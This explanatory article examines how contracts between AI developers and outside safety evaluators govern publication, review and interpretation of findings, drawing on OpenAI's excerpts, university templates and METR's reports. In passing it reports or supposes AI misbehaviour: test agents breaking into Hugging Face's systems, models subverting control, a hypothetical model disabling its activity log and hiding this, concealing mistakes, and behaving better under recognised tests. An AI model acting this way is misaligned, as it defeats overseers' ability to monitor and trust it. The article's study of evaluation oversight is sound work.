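# Publication terms in sponsored AI safety research and sponsors' control over interpretation

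## What is sponsored AI safety research, and what can a sponsor control?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it consists of tests. Researchers test whether a model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT) would help someone build a weapon, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether its developer would notice if it did. Anyone with a subscription can run some of these tests, but others require a lot of computing power, a model the developer has not yet released, or the developer's internal records.

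Sponsored research is research that another organization, the sponsor, supports with money, computing credits, staff time, data or access to its systems. In AI safety, the sponsor is often the company whose system the researchers are evaluating. The agreement between them can determine whether the findings are published, in what form, and who gets to interpret them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or of the organisations that run them, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. A third-party evaluation is a test of a model, or of a developer's safety claims, by people outside the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines third parties more narrowly, distinguishing them from "second-party" contractors and treating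 them as independent because they have no commercial or contractual ties to developers. By that standard, an evaluator under a paid contract is a second party. OpenAI nonetheless calls its paid testers third-party assessors, and most of the industry does the same, so readers can infer from the label that evaluators work outside the developer, but very little about their obligations to it.

### Four forms of sponsorship

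The simplest form of sponsored safety research is the paid evaluation contract, in which a developer hires an outside organisation to test a model or a safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, and no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money. This rule on results removes the most direct incentive to report favourable findings, but an evaluator still wants to win the next contract, and other business between the two firms may matter more than the fee. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an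 open letter that evaluators in this position should have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

An evaluator can also refuse a company's money and still depend on the company. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Donations provide most of its funding. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and declines donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which companies meter model use), and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access. Free model use and access are in-kind support, meaning support other than cash.

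A research grant pays for a line of work rather than a specified test. Researchers usually propose the question, and the funder chooses among the proposals. METR's donors include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, which do not build the models that METR tests. A grant from an AI company, by contrast, may fund research on the company itself. The company can influence that research without supervising anyone, by choosing which proposals to fund and whose grants to renew.

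In an invited investigation, a company asks outsiders to find out what happened after something has gone wrong. After AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, work in its offices for six days. The company under investigation holds most of the evidence and chooses whom to let in.

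These forms mix. In an "embedded assessment", for example, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's, and either the developer or the evaluator can fund the work. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own.

### Influence without payment

A sponsor can gain more control over research by providing access than by providing money. A researcher whom one foundation turns down can apply to another, but only the developer of an unreleased model can share it. The same is true of incident logs and the minutes of release decisions.

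In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trace developers' power over evaluation to their control of the data, logs and model access that evaluators need. In their account, the company controls the terms whether it pays for the work or merely invites it.

An evaluator that wants to test next year's model will also need the developer's continued goodwill, and there are only a few leading developers. This dependence can affect evaluators even if nobody threatens them. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

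METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR takes no money from AI companies, so payment cannot explain its part in this. The worry was about future investigations rather than future income, which is a more respectable motive but no weaker an influence.

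Researchers who probe models without the developer's approval risk losing their access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, and some have called for a legal safe harbour to protect them.

### Five points of control

A sponsor can control a study at five points: the choice of question, access to evidence, permission to publish, the wording of conclusions, and publicity after release. A sponsor that leaves researchers free at one of these points may still restrict them at others.

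Agreements set a study's scope, meaning the questions, dates, systems and data it may cover, before there are any findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods people use to align and control them. That is a serious question, and four months is long for this field, but the study does not cover how OpenAI decides that a model is ready for release.

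Access to evidence determines how well researchers can answer their question. Under the same programme, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors also could not read the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI answered that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but judged that it fell short of the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

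Limits of this kind are hard to see from outside, because a report that researchers found no problem reads the same whether they looked everywhere or only where the company told them to look. Apollo therefore obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. This right doesn't give Apollo more evidence, but it lets readers judge how far to rely on the evidence it has.

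The most obvious thing a sponsor can control is permission to publish. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, surveyed AI companies about their arrangements with outside evaluators and offered a range of possible answers. Evaluators might publish without the company's prior approval once the model was released, or only after the company had reviewed the text and possibly cut it. The company might commit in advance to including an independent report, uncut, in the document that accompanies the model's release. Or the company might review the report and publish it itself.

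A sponsor that allows a report to be published may still have a say in how its conclusions are worded. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. For new evaluator firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship.

Nearly everyone who hears about a report learns of it through publicity and never opens the report itself. They see a press release, a headline, or a few lines in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, often omit details of method, and in some cases do not name the evaluators at all. Unless the agreement restricts it, the developer can describe a published report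 however it likes.

Control over interpretation is power over what readers take the findings to mean. A sponsor exercises it through conclusions, emphasis, tone, summaries or publicity. It falls mostly under the last two points, and a sponsor can have it even when researchers are completely free to publish.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer, Halden, plans to sell a model for tasks that take many hours, and gives a university team early access to it. The team wants to know whether the model hides its mistakes from the person supervising it. They run 200 trials, 160 with short tasks and 40 with long ones. The model hides a mistake in 12 of the long trials and none of the short ones, so the rate is 30% on long tasks but 6% overall.

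Halden permits publication at once and doesn't remove any numbers. It asks only that the abstract give the overall rate and call concealment "rare", and that the breakdown by task length go in an appendix. On the day of release, it announces that independent researchers found no hidden mistakes in 94% of trials.

The figures are all correct, and the company has blocked nothing, but a customer who reads the announcement, or even the abstract, gets the wrong idea of the one use that matters. This is selective framing, which means presenting true findings so that choice or emphasis misleads about the whole. Halden may not be acting in bad faith. The overall rate is a natural number to put first, and people who have spent two years building a model tend to see it as the fair one.

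### The basic contract terms

The names for a sponsor's powers over a text sound alike and differ a great deal in effect.

| Term | What it means | Can the sponsor use it to stop publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval right | A contractual power to withhold consent to publication | Yes |
| Review right | A right to read a draft and comment within a set time | No, though the set time may delay publication |
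| Notice | Advance sight of a final or near-final text, for information only | No |
| Redaction | Removal of specific information from a text before publication | Not the whole text, though a conclusion may lose its support |
| Non-disclosure agreement | A promise to keep defined information secret | Yes, if the definition covers the findings |

A non-disclosure agreement can restrict the reporting of results as well as secrets, depending on how it defines "confidential information". In contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the definition includes whatever an unreleased model produces under test. If a contract uses that definition, the findings are themselves confidential and the researchers need consent to report them.

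Companies do not always distinguish between rights to review, redact and approve. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would "review and approve" assessors' publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. This is an approval right, although a limited right to redact would serve to protect confidentiality and a right to review would serve to check accuracy. In October 2026 OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends something close to this. The developer would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction was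 material to the conclusions.

### What each side has at stake

Researchers and the public need unwelcome results to be published because people may act on them, by delaying a release or declining to use a product. If a sponsor can block unfavourable results, its favourable ones also become less informative, because readers cannot tell whether they are typical or were selected for publication. This harms the sponsor too, at least if it wanted outside evaluation to win the trust of customers and governments. Marc Warner, who runs the Accenture business that is evaluating Anthropic, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". In a public letter, more than 200 researchers have asked for independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

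Sponsors worry most about leaks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious actors could use it, or it is commercially sensitive, like information about computing power and training. Developers also worry that an evaluator who has worked inside one company will take what they learned to a rival. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working for two developers at once. The evaluator METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename.

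Companies also have reason to fear factual errors. Outsiders who spend a few days or weeks with unfamiliar systems will get some things wrong, and often only the company's own staff can correct them. Brundage and colleagues argue for much stronger outside scrutiny, but they still want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual mistakes, provided that it gives them no undue influence over conclusions. A report may also describe a weakness that attackers could exploit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix such problems before publication.

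Developers sometimes give evaluators a version of a model without its usual safeguards so that they can measure its underlying capabilities. A newspaper that reports the results as though they described the product on sale will alarm readers about something they cannot buy, so a sponsor that asks for a clarifying sentence in the abstract is helping readers. But a sponsor that merely wants to avoid embarrassment can make the same request in the same words, and Charnock and colleagues list reputational and legal risk among developers' concerns about giving evaluators access.

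Some of this conflict would remain even if everyone behaved well, because the information a company regards as its crucial intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The clearest case is training information, which Anthropic lists among the things it cannot publish. Apollo has agreed with OpenAI to investigate, among other questions, whether training itself gives models a reason to subvert their controls.

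## How do contract terms decide whether a finding can be published?

Research contracts rarely forbid publication explicitly. When they do prevent it, the cause is usually a combination of clauses that look harmless individually. For example, one clause may give the sponsor ownership of the results, another may treat the sponsor's property as confidential, and a third may let the researchers publish anything that is not confidential. Together, these ordinary clauses prevent the researchers from publishing any of the results.

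Universities and companies have negotiated clauses like these for decades, and several organizations have published templates. These templates are a useful baseline for AI evaluation contracts, few of which are public.

### Ownership and confidentiality

Whoever owns the results can normally decide what happens to them, but a contract can separate ownership from the right to publish. The UK's Lambert toolkit, a set of template contracts for universities and companies, includes both arrangements. Under *Model Collaboration Agreement 1* (2018), the university owns the results and licenses the company to use them. Agreement 4 gives the results to the company but still permits academic publication, according to *University and business collaboration agreements* (2018). Agreement 5, which the drafters thought more suitable for contract research, also gives the results to the company but does not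 permit academic publication. So a sponsor that wants to own the results for use in its products doesn't need to control publication as well.

The definition of confidential information usually matters more than ownership. A narrow definition covers only what the sponsor hands over. MeHI's *Sponsored Research Agreement* (2022), a template from the Massachusetts eHealth Institute, also treats the sponsor's information as confidential only if the institution agreed in writing to accept it before receiving it. WPI's *Sponsored Research Agreement* (2019), from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, covers information that one party gives the other and either labels as confidential or that a reasonable business person would understand to be confidential. It excludes anything the recipient develops independently. Under terms like these, a result isn't confidential merely because it concerns the sponsor's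 product.

A broad definition of confidential information also covers what the researchers find. In *Model Collaboration Agreement 1*, each party's confidential information includes any results in which it owns the intellectual property. This is harmless in that agreement because the university owns the results. But if the ownership clause gave them to the company and nothing else changed, the university's findings would become the company's confidential information, and the researchers would depend entirely on the separate clause that lets them publish.

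Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, dealt with this problem in a contract for rapidly testing possible treatments for Ebola and Zika. As *University and business collaboration agreements* summarises it, the treatment's developer owns the results, but the definition of confidential information excludes them. The testing institution may publish results, including poor or negative ones, and may tell the health bodies coordinating the response that a test is under way and whose product it is testing. This is more like testing an unreleased AI model than most university research is, because an outside laboratory tests a company's unproven product and other people need to know quickly if it fails.

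### Review periods and patent delays

Researchers who have a right to publish normally have to show the sponsor a draft first. *Contract Accord 3* (2019), guidance from the University-Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP), accepts this as reasonable. A company may find its confidential information or a patentable invention in the draft, and publishing an invention too early can prevent the company from patenting it. Under the guidance, the company gets a limited time to read and comment, and should not be able to restrict publication by doing nothing.

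The time sponsors get varies. Under the policy in *Research Agreements*, UC Davis accepts research only if the scientific results can be published or otherwise promptly disseminated, though it allows sponsors a short delay. A model clause from the National Academies Press is worded almost the same as WPI's but gives sponsors somewhat less time.

| Template or policy | Time for the sponsor to review | Further delay for a patent application |
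|---|---|---|
| MeHI | 30 days | Up to 30 or 60 days, as the parties choose |
| WPI | 60 days before submission | 75 days, or until someone files the application if that is sooner |
| *Model Collaboration Agreement 1* | Draft 30, 60 or 90 days before submission; the sponsor must object within 15 or 30 days | A maximum number of months that the parties fill in |
| National Academies Press | 45 days before submission | A further delay |
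| UC Davis | 30 to 60 days | Part of the same 30 to 60 days |

A WPI researcher therefore waits at most 135 days before submitting a paper. That may be tolerable in a field where journals take months to review papers. The delay would matter more to an AI evaluator that publishes on its own website, without waiting for journal review, and the developer might release the model in the meantime.

The grounds on which a sponsor can object matter as much as the number of days it has to object. Under *Model Collaboration Agreement 1*, the company can delay a paper to seek a patent or similar protection, and it can keep its own confidential "background" (roughly, what it brought to the project) out of print. It cannot object on the grounds that it dislikes the conclusion. If it misses the deadline, the university may publish. For companies worried that one overlooked email could expose a trade secret,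 the template has an optional phrase that still lets the university publish the results if the company doesn't respond, but always requires written consent to publish the company's confidential background.

A fixed review period can still add up to a longer delay if the sponsor may review every revision. According to a note in the MeHI template, an institution may want to limit review to the first manuscript to avoid repeated rounds, while a company may want to see each version in case a new one reveals something.

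AI contracts could adapt the patent clause to cover security flaws, even though patents will seldom be the main concern in a study of how a model misbehaves. The clause gives the sponsor extra time before publication for a stated purpose, and the delay ends on a known date or once that purpose is met.

Some public funders ask for notice before publication but not for consent. The University of Oxford's *For researchers who receive NIHR funds or support* tells researchers to send the NIHR, a British public funder of health research, a copy of each accepted paper at least 28 days before publication, and any press release at least three days before it goes out. This gives the funder time to prepare for questions.

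### When universities refuse approval rights

Many universities refuse to give sponsors approval over their publications. According to UIDP, others allow it in rare circumstances, such as a threat to national security or public health, but even then UIDP says the restriction should be temporary. UIDP also warns researchers against "side" agreements with a company that add restrictions outside the main contract, and it considers trade secret protection for results generally incompatible with publishing them.

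Universities refuse approval clauses for practical reasons as well as on principle. Restrictions on publication can endanger an American university's tax position and its exemption from export controls, which depends on freedom to publish. Doctoral students also need to publish their theses. A commercial AI evaluator has no students and no charitable status to protect, so it has fewer outside reasons to refuse an approval clause and fewer to cite when a developer asks for one.

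Publication terms can also depend on whether an AI evaluation is treated as research or as a testing service. UIDP covers fee-for-service testing in a separate document from its publication guidance. A company that pays a laboratory to test a prototype usually expects the results to stay private, and Lambert Agreement 5 reflects that expectation. Developers often contract for safety evaluations as this kind of service, then publicly cite them as evidence that a model is safe, which makes the case for keeping the results private much weaker.

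### Names, termination and duties that survive

Contracts may restrict how either side uses the other's name. Under the MeHI template, the sponsor needs the institution's consent to use its name in any public announcement, and the institution may refuse for any reason. Such a clause would have stopped Halden, the invented developer in the previous section, from naming the university team in its misleading announcement, though it could still have referred to "independent researchers". Restricting the researchers can do more harm, because a team that may not name its sponsor cannot tell readers who paid for the work. WPI requires each side to get approval before using the other's name in publicity, but the university reserves the right to identify its sponsors in academic publications.

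Governments also impose such restrictions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a consortium of organisations that work on measuring AI systems. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, limits members' public statements about the consortium to one set paragraph and asks any member planning an opinion article to submit the draft for clearance. The FAQ does not specify how far the clearance rule applies to members' own research.

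A sponsor can also prevent a finding by ending the study early, without using the publication clause. The MeHI template lets the sponsor terminate on 60 days' notice for any reason or none. According to its notes, some institutions refuse this term because their researchers would not begin work without a commitment to the whole project. WPI lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. The optional Lambert clause requires the company to give notice, with three months suggested, and to keep paying the staff hired for the project for a time, which makes a sudden exit more expensive. Drug companies and university researchers have fought bitterly over terminated studies and the right to report on them.

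Papers often come out after a contract has ended, so it matters which terms survive. *Model Collaboration Agreement 1* expressly preserves the right to publish. The WPI template lists only its confidentiality article as surviving, with a five-year limit on secrecy. To publish after termination, researchers under that template would have to rely on a general sentence protecting rights that accrued earlier. They would probably succeed, but an express clause would save a university from having to argue the point with a hostile sponsor.

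### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025 OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that assess its models before release. The excerpts use different names for the evaluator, including "Supplier", "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", and may come from different agreements, so they should not be read as a single contract that every evaluator signed.

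One excerpt lets the evaluator use its own work product for research and academic publication, either by keeping that right or through a license back from OpenAI. On this point the excerpt is more generous than Lambert Agreement 5. But the use must be non-commercial and must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and the evaluator must also obtain OpenAI's written approval before "any publication or disclosure". On its face, the approval requirement covers a private warning to another laboratory as well as a published report.

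For an unreleased model, the definition of confidential information removes most of the right to publish. It covers the model, its outputs, and any work product that the evaluator created or discovered by using the model. If an evaluator writes its own test, runs it on its own computers through OpenAI's interface, and counts the failures itself, the failure count is still OpenAI's confidential information.

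Whether a model counts as non-public depends on the evaluator's proposed publication date, not the date of the test. This helps evaluators somewhat, since a finding that is confidential in May is no longer confidential in June if OpenAI has released the model by then. But OpenAI chooses the release date, so waiting doesn't help an evaluator that wants to publish its findings before the release, while they might still affect it.

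The definition also counts "versions and snapshots" of a model separately. OpenAI says it gives assessors early checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through development) and sometimes models with fewer safeguards. It may never release those exact versions. Read literally, the excerpt could keep an evaluator's results confidential long after the finished product goes on sale, because the evaluator tested a different snapshot. Results from a model without safeguards are often the best evidence of what the product could do if someone got past its safeguards, though they do not describe the product itself.

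Another excerpt defines confidential information even more broadly, to include the evaluator's work product, whether or not the model is public, and the terms of the agreement itself. An evaluator that signed this agreement would need permission to tell readers that OpenAI had a right to approve the report.

The excerpt on exceptions is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. Non-commercial research publications are exempt if OpenAI approves them in writing, or if the information comes from a version that it has made generally available. The two-year limit is harder to apply to an evaluator's own discoveries than to information that OpenAI hands over on a known date. OpenAI never disclosed those discoveries, so the parties could disagree about when the two years began.

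The same finding can be treated differently under different excerpts. For example, a finding may come from a model version that is already public. Under the publication excerpt, it is no longer confidential as output of a non-public model, but the evaluator still needs approval to publish it. Under the broad definition, it is confidential because it is work product. Under the exceptions, the evaluator can publish it in a non-commercial research paper. An evaluator's freedom to publish therefore depends on which of these clauses it signed, and readers of its report will usually not know which.

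### Do the excerpts limit approval to OpenAI's stated reasons?

OpenAI gave two legitimate reasons for approving publications, confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit approval to those reasons.

The publication excerpt requires "review and approval in writing" and lists no grounds for refusal. The same sentence has a separate condition for confidentiality, so the approval requirement would add little if it served only to protect secrets. The excerpt does not mention accuracy, set a deadline for an answer, or require OpenAI to give reasons. It also lacks the common provision that a party may not "unreasonably" withhold consent. This wording would let OpenAI refuse approval only because a report was embarrassing.

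That conclusion is limited because the excerpt begins with an ellipsis, and the full agreements may contain restrictions that OpenAI did not publish. American courts generally read a duty of good faith into contracts, which might rule out some refusals, but to find out, an evaluator would have to sue a company whose models it wants to test again. OpenAI has also approved substantial reports, and gives as examples METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1, and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. Evaluators could therefore publish detailed work under the system, but a list of published reports can't show whether OpenAI refused or discouraged others. The excerpts may also be out of date, because OpenAI later told Reuters that it redacts reports rather than approving their full text.

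Developers have a reason to want a right of approval: they cannot always predict which details will be sensitive, and no later payment can make a revealed detail secret again. But a narrower power could protect them. The contract could give the developer an absolute right to remove secrets that it supplied, as the optional Lambert phrase allows, and a fixed time to point out errors. The evaluator would have to consider these corrections but could reject them, because the two sides may disagree about what is accurate. Whether a test was "realistic", for instance, is partly a matter of judgment, and a developer that could settle that question alone would control much of the paper's conclusion.

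### One finding under three contracts

Suppose Halden lets an outside evaluator test its next model 45 days before the planned release. The evaluator gives the model 50 long programming jobs and tells it to leave the activity log running. In 7 of the 50, the model switches the log off and doesn't mention this in its report to the user. The evaluator finishes its draft on day 0, with one factual error about which tools the model had and one paragraph on Halden's training method that the evaluator had promised to keep secret.

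Under the approval contract, the evaluator needs Halden's written consent to publish, and the findings are confidential until Halden releases the model, as in OpenAI's publication excerpt. Under the review contract, the evaluator sends Halden a draft 30 days before publication, and Halden has 15 days to object. These are the shortest periods in the Lambert template. Halden can remove only secrets it supplied, and the contract does not count the results among them. Under the notice contract, the evaluator must give Halden a week's notice, the same period as in METR's arrangement, and must still keep Halden's secrets.

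| Day | Approval | Time-limited review | One week's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends its draft and asks for consent. | The evaluator sends its draft. | The evaluator sends the final text. |
| 5 | Halden points out the error and the secret paragraph. The evaluator fixes both. | The same happens. | The same happens. |
| 7 | The evaluator waits. | The evaluator waits. | The evaluator publishes. |
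| 15 | Halden has not answered, and has no deadline. | Halden's time for objections ends. | The report has been public for 8 days. |
| 30 | Halden says that its managers are still discussing the report. | The evaluator publishes. | Customers are asking Halden about the log. |
| 45 | Halden releases the model. The evaluator still needs consent. | Halden releases the model, 15 days after the report. | Halden releases the model, 38 days after the report. |
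| 60 | Halden may consent, refuse or go on waiting. | No further step remains. | No further step remains. |

Halden gets its error corrected and its secret removed by day 5 under all three contracts. The right to approve publication gives it nothing more on the two grounds that OpenAI cites, but it does let Halden delay publication by waiting, without ever refusing approval.

The review contract also has weaknesses. If the draft describes a monitoring method that Halden wants to patent, and the contract allows the longer delay in the MeHI template, publication moves from day 30 to day 90, which is 45 days after the release. Under WPI's maximum periods, it could move to day 135. Halden would need a real invention to justify the delay. Few findings about misbehaviour contain one, but a report that explains how a safeguard failed may have to describe the safeguard, which might be patentable.

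The effect of the review contract also depends heavily on how it defines confidential information. If it used OpenAI's definition, the deadline would lose most of its value. Halden would have until day 15 to require the evaluator to remove every result from the draft, and on day 30 the evaluator could publish only a description of its methods.

One week's notice gets the finding published fastest but carries the most risk for Halden. If the report described a way for attackers to switch off the log, a week might not be long enough to fix the flaw. Halden could ask for more time, but the evaluator could refuse. If the evaluator published the secret paragraph by mistake, Halden could sue only after the damage was done. A notice contract therefore works best when the evaluator is careful and the report contains little that an attacker could use. If the report does contain such details, the contract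 can delay only those details for a short, fixed period.

### If the developer never releases the model

Suppose Halden cancels the model on day 40. By then the report is already out, on day 7 under the notice contract or day 30 under the review contract, and the cancellation doesn't withdraw it. If Halden had cancelled on day 3 instead, the evaluator could still have published on the same dates, although Halden might have insisted on removing unpublished details of the model that it had supplied in confidence.

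Under the approval contract, the model is non-public on every date that the evaluator could propose, so the finding stays confidential permanently unless Halden permits publication. A two-year limit like the one in OpenAI's exceptions would help only if it were in the evaluator's contract, and even then Halden could argue that the result is a trade secret. That argument has some basis, because information about what failed can help a rival avoid repeating an expensive mistake. The evaluator might win, but it would have to risk a lawsuit over a model that no one can buy, and it might still need Halden's approval under the publication clause.

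Halden could reasonably object that there is little public interest in a product it has withdrawn. If it cancelled the model because of the evaluator's finding, as it may have, it would then get bad press for acting responsibly. But the company may use the model internally or train the next one in the same way. Other developers may also be about to make the same mistake, and they may particularly need to know about a finding serious enough to stop a release.

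The parties could settle this in advance by letting the evaluator publish on the day of release or after a fixed number of months, whichever comes first. WPI's patent clause works this way, since the delay ends after 75 days even if nobody has filed the application. Halden would keep its launch plans private for a time, and the evaluator would know when it signed the contract how long it might have to wait to publish.

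## What publication terms have outside evaluators of AI models obtained?

The nonprofit evaluator METR often discloses how much control a developer had over the text of its reports. Some reports open with a note on independence, and others describe the terms in an appendix or a footnote. These notes show that METR's terms changed over several years but did not improve steadily. In May 2026, METR published a report on four companies, none of which had a right to approve it, but in June it again needed OpenAI's approval for a report on a single model.

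METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with a developer and the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. Anyone can download those models, so METR needed no permission to test them or publish its findings. Publication terms matter for the 12 partnerships, where METR depended on a developer for access or information.

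### Informal pilots and OpenAI's approval, 2023 to 2025

The earliest partnership on the list dates from March 2023 and covers GPT-4 and Claude. METR was then a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Its early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others was informal pilots, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. The companies gave it some non-public access and computing credits, but not the formal arrangements or the commitment to continued access that it wanted. Without these, an evaluator has little bargaining power over publication, because a developer that dislikes its demands can choose not to invite it back.

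OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before METR published it in August 2025. As a result, METR removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some background on an interim report it had given OpenAI, and details of its "assurance checklist", according to a reply by METR's Lucas Sato on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

The checklist is probably the most important item for a reader. It lists assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm because METR cannot check them itself, for example that nobody trained the model to conceal an ability. METR's conclusions depend partly on the answers, so a reader who can't see the exact questions and answers has to trust that OpenAI answered honestly and that METR was right to judge the answers good enough.

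In October 2025 METR reported on gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI had run experiments to test whether someone could retrain the model for dangerous purposes, and METR reviewed the methods. A non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its account for review and approval. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that bore on catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or add new ones, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was wise.

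One of METR's 17 recommendations asked OpenAI for clear criteria for when a model reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, which it had fixed in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them. METR complained about this in its published account. Its discussion of OpenAI's response had originally also compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft, but OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference, which it did.

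METR called this a material edit but said that its conclusions had not changed. That seems right, since the criticism is still there. OpenAI requested the edit for confidentiality, one of its two stated reasons for reviewing publications, but the edit removed a comparison that might have helped readers judge for themselves whether OpenAI had dealt with the criticism or only reworded its paper.

The next report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, also needed approval, this time from OpenAI's "comms and legal team". Lawyers can check a text for secrets, but communications staff normally look after a company's reputation, so their involvement is harder to explain by confidentiality alone.

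This report showed more clearly than the GPT-5 one where METR had relied on what OpenAI told it. METR published a table listing its key assumptions beside a summary of the information OpenAI had provided, and warned that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements. One assumption concerned METR's forecast that the length of programming task OpenAI's models could complete half the time would stay below 20 hours over the next six months. The entry beside it says only that OpenAI shared confidential information on the subject, so readers cannot see the evidence supporting the forecast.

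### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments, in risk reports the company writes itself, that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic therefore decides what to withhold from its own reports as well as what METR may publish about them.

The first of these reviews dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR its report with and without the planned redactions and asked METR to comment on them publicly. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

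METR found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. It identified two that were material to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into training Claude Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the withheld information, and the final public report disclosed that Anthropic had shared such information with METR. This is more informative than a plain redaction because readers know which part of the argument rests on evidence they cannot see.

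Anthropic also reviewed METR's text under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, made no changes, and agreed to link to it as written. METR thought a review was reasonable because the material was so sensitive. The two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks and would not judge METR's conclusions. Such an understanding has some value between organisations that want to keep working together, but it would be hard to enforce if they fell out.

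The published review leaves out much of METR's original criticism, largely because Anthropic fixed the problems while the two organizations revised their documents side by side between August and October. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. In one case, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

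Review ought to work this way, and it gave the public a better report. But the published review assesses the corrected version, so it makes Anthropic's reports look more reliable than they are before anyone checks them.

METR avoided this problem in 2026 by publishing two versions of each review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the original version it received of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then published a second review that covered Anthropic's revisions. It advised readers to use the first review. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it thought several of the supporting claims were weak, and that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests.

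METR did the same in May for the automated research section of another risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating such research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the key question, the most reassuring answer employees could choose was a less than 50% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one participant had never directly answered the question.

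METR's original review treats this last point as a significant issue. The updated review removes it because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. In both versions, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish the company's conclusion, but agreed with it based on other evidence, including METR's own tests.

Anthropic had a general veto over the publication of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It also had the right to redact sensitive information, though METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic used neither power. METR explains that the veto existed because they were still piloting the process, and that METR aims to limit future publication reviews to redactions.

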